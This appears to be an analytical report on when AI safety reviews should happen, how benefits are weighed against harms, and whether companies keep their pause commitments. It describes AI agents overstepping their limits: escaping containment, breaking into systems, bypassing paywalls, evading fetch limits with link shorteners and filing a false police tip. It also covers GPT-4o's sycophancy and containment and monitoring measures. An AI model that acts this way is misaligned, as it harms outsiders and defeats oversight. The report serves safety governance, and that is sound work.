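Sometimes nobody foresees a harm. OpenAI's evaluations, for example, did not capture the way its long-running model worked around restrictions. In other cases, someone warns of the harm but is overruled. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, some of its testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

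Better prediction helps mainly with harms that nobody foresaw. If executives launched a product despite an accurate warning, a second warning probably wouldn't have stopped them. A more precise forecast might have been harder to dismiss, but giving a reviewer the power to refuse the launch would have been more reliable.

The value of better forecasting depends on what share of harms were unforeseen. Suppose a new method would have revealed half of all unforeseen harms in time to prevent them. If 80 of a company's 100 serious incidents were unforeseen, the method could have prevented 40. If only 20 were unforeseen, it could have prevented 10, and the company would do better to find out why it ignored warnings about the other 80.

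Many incidents would fit neither description neatly. A tester may have noticed the problem but told only a colleague, or a team may have expected a harm to affect ten people when it affected 10,000. Sometimes the company took a warning seriously but its safeguard failed. A useful count would keep these cases separate, since each needs a different remedy.

Public records are not detailed enough to count how often someone foresaw a harm before release. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children by type of harm and by whether the underlying failure was in technology, organisation, governance or use. An organisational failure could mean that managers ignored a warning or that nobody thought to check, and only the company's own files would show which. The investor filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied have the same gap, because a company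 that warns its shareholders about a risk does not mention which employees opposed the launch.

To measure how often harms are foreseen before release, researchers would need a random sample of serious incidents and the dated pre-launch documents for each one: the assessment, the test results, the testers' comments, staff messages and the minutes of the decision. They would record whether anyone had described the harm, how specifically, whether a person with authority had read the warning, and what that person did about it.

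Researchers would need the same documents for launches that went well, because a reviewer who raises 200 worries about every product will seem to have foreseen any accident. To guard against hindsight bias, the people who code the documents should not know which launches ended badly.

Companies have little reason to publish the warnings they ignored, but courts can order them to produce documents in a lawsuit, and embedded evaluators could read the files on site. For ordinary harms, researchers could start with the impact assessments that Canada's federal departments publish. They could compare the effects each department expected with the complaints and successful appeals over the next two years. This would show how well officials foresee harm, but not how often they overrule a warning, since a department is unlikely to publish the objections it dismissed.

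## At which stage does safety review have to happen?

A forecast of a model's behaviour, however accurate, is useful only before the model begins to act. Developers used to hold their main safety review just before launch, which made sense when models could only answer questions and nobody outside the company could use them before launch. Companies now give unreleased models tools, long tasks and access to the company's internal systems, so a model can do damage before its launch review, or without ever having one.

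In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Even a strict launch review would not have examined that model.

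Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview widely for six weeks when the company announced its restricted release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Developers have not always introduced safeguards earlier in response. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

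### What a review can catch at each stage

METR found that company safety frameworks often schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. But a test is a gate only if someone has to approve the result before work continues. The stages compare roughly as follows.

| Stage | What a review can catch | Main cost | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A bad purpose, missing groups of people, needless permissions | Staff time, spent partly on guesses | Canada's federal departments, some companies that build applications |
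| During training | Dangerous abilities as they appear, cheating, attempts to escape | Idle computers, and results that are hard to interpret | Microsoft tests models; OpenAI monitors them |
| Before internal deployment | Behaviour that becomes dangerous with access to company systems | Researchers wait for their best tool | OpenAI and Anthropic; Google DeepMind for some high-risk uses |
| Launch | Misuse by strangers, weak filters | Lost sales and a possible lead for competitors | Most frontier developers |
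| After updates | New abilities, new connections, effects on users | Repeated testing of a product already on sale | OpenAI, Anthropic, Canada's federal departments |

Suppose a developer is building a coding agent that sometimes deletes useful files it mistakes for rubbish. At the concept stage, a reviewer can ask whether the agent needs permission to delete anything, while it is still very easy to withhold that permission. During training, monitoring software may record the deletions, but researchers may not realise they matter because the test environment contains no real files. Before internal deployment, testers can replay the work of the company's own engineers and count how many useful files the agent would have deleted.

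At launch, the reviewers can still make the agent ask for permission before each deletion, though retraining it is expensive by then. If an update later connects the agent to customers' cloud storage, the same rare mistake could destroy a firm's only copy of its records. The launch reviewers had no reason to consider this, so someone has to review the agent again.

Launch is still the right time to judge some risks. How well a filter stops terrorists from misusing a system, for example, matters most when people outside the organisation get access. Testers also need the finished product, with its filters and terms of use, which usually isn't ready until shortly before launch. But other risks arise earlier, which is the case against relying on a launch review.

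### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

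Anthropic reported similar trouble with its own tests on 30 July. In three incidents, Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission while taking hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access, and the company found the January incident only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Using Claude to check Claude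 transcripts is a weakness, though no team of people could have read 9.2 million.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a different kind of accident while testing Claude Mythos 5 for hacking skills. It had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 test runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The filters that protect the public version were off, as is usual in such tests.

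A milder group of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

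In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 was already available to the public, so a pre-launch review would have come too early to stop this. A review of the task might have helped if someone had asked whether the model needed to be able to submit forms on live websites.

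These incidents are strong evidence that models can affect outsiders during testing and internal use, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because several came to light months late. The rate also seems to depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, most of which probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything serious. In the British tests, where a model had a hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters, the rate was 21%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it suggests that a reviewer should examine what a model can reach as carefully as the model itself.

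### How the companies responded

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the summer's incidents partly on poor operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and it now aims to report on model behaviour more often between its scheduled reports. The AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

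OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it trained smaller models and checked its safeguards. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in September it recommended written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

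eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. This addresses the July failure more directly than another test of the model would have done, since the model had got out through the systems around it.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November OpenAI published a description of how it now manages a model from training to release. The process has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

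During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. It monitors everything the models produce. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no off switch.

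OpenAI has several reasons to be strict this early. The models have not finished their safety training, and they perform huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also sometimes run models on a larger scale than any customer would. In one project, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

The containment failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in it and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. Its systems also now stop the work automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which matters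 because a 35-second switch is of limited use if people take hours to decide to press it.

Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work outside the sealed environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Beforehand, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without saying so.

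Some of these tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. The company also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons for staff as for the public. By default, employees who use Codex must have a tool switched on that sends risky actions to them for a decision.

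External deployment gives access to strangers who may want to use the model to do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more tests, attacks its own filters with automated tools and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Staff also look again at the alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. After launch, investigators search for misuse across several accounts at once.

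The sequence is sensible because each stage deals with the danger that the next increase in access creates. It also fits what OpenAI learned from its long-running model, whose failures appeared in limited internal use after earlier tests missed them. But OpenAI staff decide whether a model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, but no one outside the company has a formal say in whether staff can start using a model.

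### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has surveyed them about when safety testing takes place. In both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI answered that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, which the surveys define as the point at which many teams can use a model for normal work.

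Other companies reported running external tests before broad internal use. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, one said it had completed them, and another said it had completed some, including all those for hacking and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one company besides OpenAI reported finishing external tests first. Testing before internal use is therefore possible for at least some developers, though the answers do not show how thorough the tests were.

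The companies also differed on how much testing they required before broad internal use. In 2025 one had no formal requirements, while another said it made the same effort for internal and external deployment. In 2026 one company described formal requirements less strict than those for public release.

OpenAI chose none of the standard answers to this question in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 it pointed to its rule that models at the Critical level need safeguards during development, and added that it had no such models. By 2026 it thought the risk began one level lower, at High capability in cybersecurity, because such a model might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It described a system that monitors its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and said it was speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards. Neither answer named a test that a model had to pass before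 staff could use it.

The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, a month before the Hugging Face incident. By November, OpenAI was describing alignment tests that it ran itself before internal use, but it still lists testing by outsiders among its preparations for a public release. That may change, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin work inside the company.

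### When a system needs another review

A review can become out of date even if everyone did it well. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists three examples of events that could undermine its reasons for accepting a model's risk:

- **Changed capability:** further training has significantly altered what the model can do.
- **New integrations:** people use the model in a riskier way, or OpenAI has connected it to its own systems in a way that increases the risk.
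- **A serious incident:** something has gone wrong that the earlier assessment may not have allowed for.

For models that fall under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI then carries out a new assessment and updates its report as appropriate. When it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed, it may also run lighter tests to find out whether it needs a full assessment.

Someone has to notice these events, and a product team that adds an integration may not think of it as a change in risk. Companies could make this easier by naming specific changes that always lead to a review, such as letting a model delete files, spend money or send messages to outsiders for the first time. The developer may also not know about changes a customer makes. If a hospital connects its cancer detector to the booking system, so that women with clear scans no longer get a follow-up appointment, only the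 hospital can order the new review.

Reviews at fixed intervals catch changes that nobody noticed. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is the weakest, because customers may keep using the old model long after the new one appears, and a planned release can be delayed.

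A review held only every six months could also have missed the whole nine weeks between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and the public launch of Fable 5. Anthropic's schedule of a risk report every three to six months is somewhat better, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can rely on dates alone. OpenAI also assesses the framework itself at least once a year, which could reveal that its list of triggers is too short.

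### Do early gates slow research too much?

Early safety reviews can slow research badly. A developer may produce dozens of trial versions of a model, and if each of 30 versions has to wait two days for approval, the project loses 60 days. Researchers increasingly use the newest model to help build the next, so a delay to one also delays the other. Early reviews also delay safety research, because researchers can't study how a model misbehaves until they are allowed to run it.

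An unfinished model is also hard to judge. Halfway through training, a model may behave badly only because it has not yet had safety training, and a low score on a capability test may be out of date within weeks. A strict gate at this point could stop harmless projects and let through some that later become dangerous.

Supporters of early review reply that the requirements can increase as a model gets more access. While the model is in a sealed environment, reviewers only have to decide whether the environment would contain it if it were unsafe. They need evidence about the model's behaviour before it gets access to company systems, and about its filters before the public can use it. In the example, all 30 versions could share one review of the sealed environment, and perhaps three would go on to wider use and each need their own review. These four reviews, at two days each, would take eight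 days instead of 60.

OpenAI applies a similar principle to capability with its High and Critical levels. A developer needs both kinds of rule, because a weak model with access to customers' bank accounts can do a lot of damage, and a very capable one may not stay in the environment its developers built for it.

The reply is convincing as long as the environment stays sealed, but OpenAI's failed in July and again in September, so developers also need to monitor what models do during research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as one of its methods, alongside fixed tests and audits in which people or models try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring suits unfinished models because it can be done without judging the final product, and it delays research only when it finds something.

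Going without early gates can also delay training. OpenAI's pauses in August and September stopped some of its most important training for more than three weeks in total. A gap in containment led directly to the September pause, and an escape was one of the two reasons for the August pause. Spending a few days checking the environment beforehand would have caused less delay, if the check had found the gaps.

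## How are benefits weighed against harms?

A review at any stage may find that a system will help many people and hurt some. Someone then has to decide whether the help is worth the harm. Most companies decide this when a team chooses what to build, but the usual scoring methods leave harm out.

### How product teams choose what to build

Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, studied whether product teams would consider harm if doing so was part of the method. They recruited 15 people who work on AI products, including designers, data scientists and business strategists, through an advertisement that didn't mention ethics. Four teams played the staff of an invented education company and sorted six product ideas. Working alone, participants first rated each idea on 15 questions, which covered harm and bias as well as revenue, data and running costs. The team then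 placed the idea on a grid of risk against benefit.

All four teams put the same two ideas in the worst corner of the grid: a camera system that watches pupils for signs of cheating in exams, and a system that grades teachers using classroom footage, test scores and student evaluations. Participants thought grading teachers might benefit school administrators a good deal, but decided that the risk to the teachers, who would neither use the system nor pay for it, mattered more.

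The teams agreed quickly about risk but argued much longer about benefit, often asking "but benefits for whom?" A programming tutor might save a university money but deprive students of paid work as tutors. Essay-marking software would mostly help teachers, who would not be buying it. Giving such a product a single score for benefit requires deciding whose benefit counts.

The study shows that teams can take harm into account when a form includes a question about it. It does not show that they do so at work, where their bonuses may depend on the answer. Most participants had no say in which new products their employers built. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode their choices in favour of ambitious, risky ideas that followed market trends.

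Those few also named the scoring methods they use. One is RICE, which stands for reach, impact, confidence and effort:

RICE score = (reach × impact × confidence) ÷ effort

Reach is the number of people the product will affect in a given period. Impact is how much it advances the company's goal for each person, often on a scale from 0.25 to 3. Confidence is a percentage, and effort is the number of months the work would take one person. With invented figures, two of the education company's ideas might score as follows.

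| | Exam cameras | Story-writing app |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (pupils a term) | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Effort (person-months) | 8 | 4 |
| **RICE score** | **8,000** | **2,000** |

The cameras easily score highest. If they wrongly flagged 2% of pupils as cheats, or 800 a term, their score would still be 8,000, because the formula doesn't include harm. Selling the cameras to twice as many schools would double both the score and the number of false accusations.

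Safeguards lower the score because they add effort. If the engineers spend four more months building a way for teachers to check each alert, effort rises to 12 and the score falls to 5,333. The protection this gives pupils does not raise the score. A careful manager could lower the impact figure to allow for false accusations, but the method doesn't require it. It would be simpler to reject unacceptable ideas first and use RICE only to rank the rest.

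### Three rules at frontier companies

Frontier developers do have written rules about harm, but the rules differ in whether benefits count and in which harms count.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a limit on residual risk that applies no matter how useful the model would be. Benefits may still influence the decision indirectly, because the framework gives no number for the limit and someone has to choose one.

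Anthropic instead requires each of its risk reports to address whether the benefits to the world justify the risk. In its February 2026 report, it judged that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test". It said that, as a leading developer, it can put extra effort into valuable uses such as life sciences and education, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. It did not quantify the benefits or the risks. It considered the risks low, and said that it might have to rely more on its case about benefits if the risks rose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report reached the same conclusion.

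These benefits depend largely on Anthropic staying at the frontier, so the company could cite them in favour of almost any model that keeps it there. Anthropic also concedes that its success may speed up developers with weaker safeguards, and that it is unclear whether faster AI development is good or bad overall. Anthropic describes this uncertainty as a caveat, but it is a large one to leave out of a test with a positive result.

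Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Anthropic may cite marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high. If it does, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve a risk report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

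### One model and three answers

Suppose a developer has a model that would save 400 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but could also help someone make a weapon that kills 50,000 people (both figures are invented). The developer can release it with ordinary filters or with strict ones, which would also block some legitimate biologists.

| | Ordinary filters | Strict filters |
|---|---|---|
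| Yearly chance of an attack | 10 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 50 | 15 |
| Lives saved a year | 400 | 390 |
| Expected net lives saved | 350 | 375 |

If the company's limit is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it releases neither version. If it weighs benefits against harms, it releases the model with strict filters, because 375 is more than 350.

Now suppose a rival already sells an equally capable model with ordinary filters, and anyone planning an attack could use that instead. A company that counts only marginal risk will conclude that neither version of its own model adds danger, so it will choose ordinary filters, which save ten more lives.

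This last calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes that every attacker would find and use the rival's model. It also counts only the harms the new model would add beyond the rival's, but counts the benefits in full. If the rival's model already saves 380 of the 400 lives, the new one saves only 20 more.

The argument from marginal risk is also dangerous when every company uses it. If five companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not reduce the danger, even though the five could remove it by all withdrawing their models. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk partly addresses this problem, because it lets readers see how large the shared danger is.

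All these rules rely on an estimate of risk after safeguards, which is accurate only if the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. No harm is known to have followed, but any estimate made in those months that assumed the filters covered everyone was too low.

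### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose a chatbot has 200 million conversations a day and fails badly in 1 of every 100,000. If 1 in 100 of those 2,000 daily failures seriously harms someone, that is 20 people a day, or 7,300 a year. This scale is realistic, since 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Benefits also grow with use. If the average conversation saves a minute, users save about 3.3 million hours a day. To cancel this out, each of the 2,000 failures would have to be as bad as losing about 1,670 hours, most of a year's full-time work. By this calculation, the chatbot is probably worth having.

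But the total does not show who is harmed. Suppose a million of the daily conversations are with people in serious distress, and all 2,000 failures happen in those conversations. The failure rate for people in distress is then 1 in 500, 200 times the average, while nearly all the saved minutes go to other people. A company that looked only at the average would not know that its product was unfit for one group of users.

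The total also leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. An office worker who loses an hour to a wrong answer can make up the time, but a patient who stops taking essential medicine on a chatbot's advice may die.

Two dangers with the same expected harm can need very different treatment. A fault that kills one person a day causes 365 deaths a year. An event that would kill 365,000 people, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, causes the same number of deaths a year on average. A company can discover the daily deaths within weeks and correct the fault. The other danger would cause no deaths in most years, and the company might take this as evidence of safety.

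Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damages by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding up the results. When it chooses which threats to focus on, it also considers how hard it would be to get an early warning, and it favours prevention where warnings are unlikely.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to weigh good figures against a vague worry when it updated GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT.

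OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change looked good separately, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

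Before launch, OpenAI ran several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing on sycophancy, which had no test |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
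| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but testers did not explicitly flag it during hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

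OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few experts' impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

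OpenAI treated user ratings as evidence that the update was useful, but people tend to enjoy agreement, so the model's excessive agreement probably raised those ratings. A trial with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The testers had noticed something the ratings could not show, but they had no figure to weigh against the ratings.

This is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If testers object to half of all updates, stopping a launch whenever any tester objects would block many good ones.

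OpenAI then committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or a tester's judgement, and even if users like the model. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process, planned an extra trial stage for some updates, during which volunteers would give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its earlier, shorter account, OpenAI said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

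The new rule is an improvement because a tester's concern can now stop the launch of a model with good ratings. But OpenAI did not say how serious or widespread the concern has to be, so managers will still have to weigh testers' concerns against a model's popularity.

### The case for numerical weighing

Supporters of numerical weighing argue that holding back a useful system also harms people. In the drug-research example, a company that follows its fixed limit forgoes saving an expected 375 lives a year. Supporters say these deaths should count as much as those of attack victims, even though the people are harder to identify.

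Anthropic faced a similar problem in February. It considered applying its strongest filters to everything that might help an expert team develop a new biological weapon, but this could have slowed useful research in the life sciences. A fixed limit on risk would have ignored that effect on research. Anthropic took it into account, and did not know whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test.

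Critics can also challenge a judgement more easily when it is stated in numbers. If a company writes that it treats one bad failure as equal to 100 lost hours, a patients' group can object that 100 is far too low and show how the result changes at 10,000. The group could not do this if the company had said only that it considered all the relevant factors.

People often object that estimates of severe risks are too uncertain to add up. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report estimates the chance that well-resourced groups will create and use a new biological weapon much worse than Covid. It puts the chance that any one group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these ranges widens the uncertainty, so the highest overall estimate, 1 in 50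 per decade, is 400 times the lowest, 1 in 20,000. Thezvi thinks even the high end may be too low.

If such an event would cost $20 trillion, the expected cost per decade is $1 billion at one end of the range and $400 billion at the other. Suppose that withholding a model would eliminate this risk, while releasing it would bring $50 billion of benefits. The benefits of release would far exceed the expected cost under the low estimate but fall far short of it under the high one.

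Other estimates rest on very little data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy by February. The company therefore based its view of the risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They are well informed, but they all work for the company that wants to go ahead. Anthropic judged its own work favourably, and thezvi writes, "Obviously they cannot be objective about this."

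Defenders of the calculation can fairly answer that skipping it would not remove the uncertainty. A 400-fold range is useful to a board because it shows that the decision depends on a quantity nobody knows. But a company that takes this seriously should publish the range and say where in it the release would become a mistake. If it says only that the benefits outweigh the risks, the board and the public cannot tell how close the decision was.

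### The case for fixed limits

The main argument for setting limits in advance is that people who want to release a product can nearly always find a benefit large enough to justify it. The blogger thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even in cases that the companies think should not count. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the version of Anthropic's policy that introduced the judgement about benefits, thezvi accepts that every decision involves such a judgement in the end, but sees writing it into the policy as another step towards not letting risks stop a release.

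A limit on harm also protects people when the total benefit to others outweighs the harm to them. At any modest exchange rate between harms and hours, the serious harm the chatbot does to 20 users each day would not outweigh 3.3 million saved hours. A rule that no group of users may face a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would protect those users however much time everyone else saved.

Critics reply that a limit only moves the weighing to an earlier date, because someone still has to choose a limit of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 and will consider the consequences of each. They are right, but a committee that sets the limit a year ahead is at least free of launch-day pressure.

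Limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk. If a company releases 20 models, each with a separate 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the combined yearly chance is about 1 in 500. The company would need a limit for all its models together, which is harder to administer because releasing a new model might then require it to withdraw an old one.

Limits can also turn out to be wrong. thezvi concedes that companies must sometimes be able to relax them, since otherwise nobody would dare set strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is waiting. Whether companies keep to their limits under competitive pressure is a separate problem.

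Limits make most sense for harms that nobody can undo, or that fall on people who get little from the product. Weighing works better for harms that are small, easy to correct and fall on the people who benefit. A school could reasonably accept essay-marking software that is sometimes a mark or two out, if teachers save enough time and pupils can ask for a second marking. It could refuse any exam camera system that falsely accuses more than one pupil in 10,000. The cameras in the RICE example accuse 200 in 10,000, so the school would reject them however much time they save.

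## Do companies keep to a safety finding when it is costly?

A written limit protects people only if the company keeps to it when it has a model waiting for release. A company faces this test when it has reason to think a model is unsafe and can act on that only by giving up time, money or a lead over its competitors. Few such cases are public, and companies are probably more willing to announce the times they held a model back than the times they went ahead.

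### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's old commitment was never quite unconditional, though many people had read it that way. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote, which in the original policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

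Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem, because the total risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped and the others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of the safeguards it once envisaged may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

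Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still unclear, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Politicians in Washington had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

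Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps its existing protections whatever its competitors do. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security against state-level thieves. Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards of this kind if other companies do or if it has a clear lead, and it promises a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are better and cost about the same. A public roadmap lists further, non-binding goals. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had promised to explain in writing, once a model reached that threshold, how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

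GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment, paused when necessary and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they prefer. They acknowledge that this option has a drawback, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. They also say that if coordination is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 partly do this.

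The change is good evidence that a company will rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes expensive. It is weaker evidence that companies override safety findings, because Anthropic had not announced any finding that required a pause and did not lower any safeguard already in place. The old rule was also flawed in that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could have meant a pause. Outsiders would have found it much harder to spot a generous reading of test results than a change in a published text.

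### Retreats at other companies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies now made theirs depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". GovAI fears that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own commitments without publishing more in return. But OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals dates from April 2025, so the weakening of pledges began before Anthropic's change.

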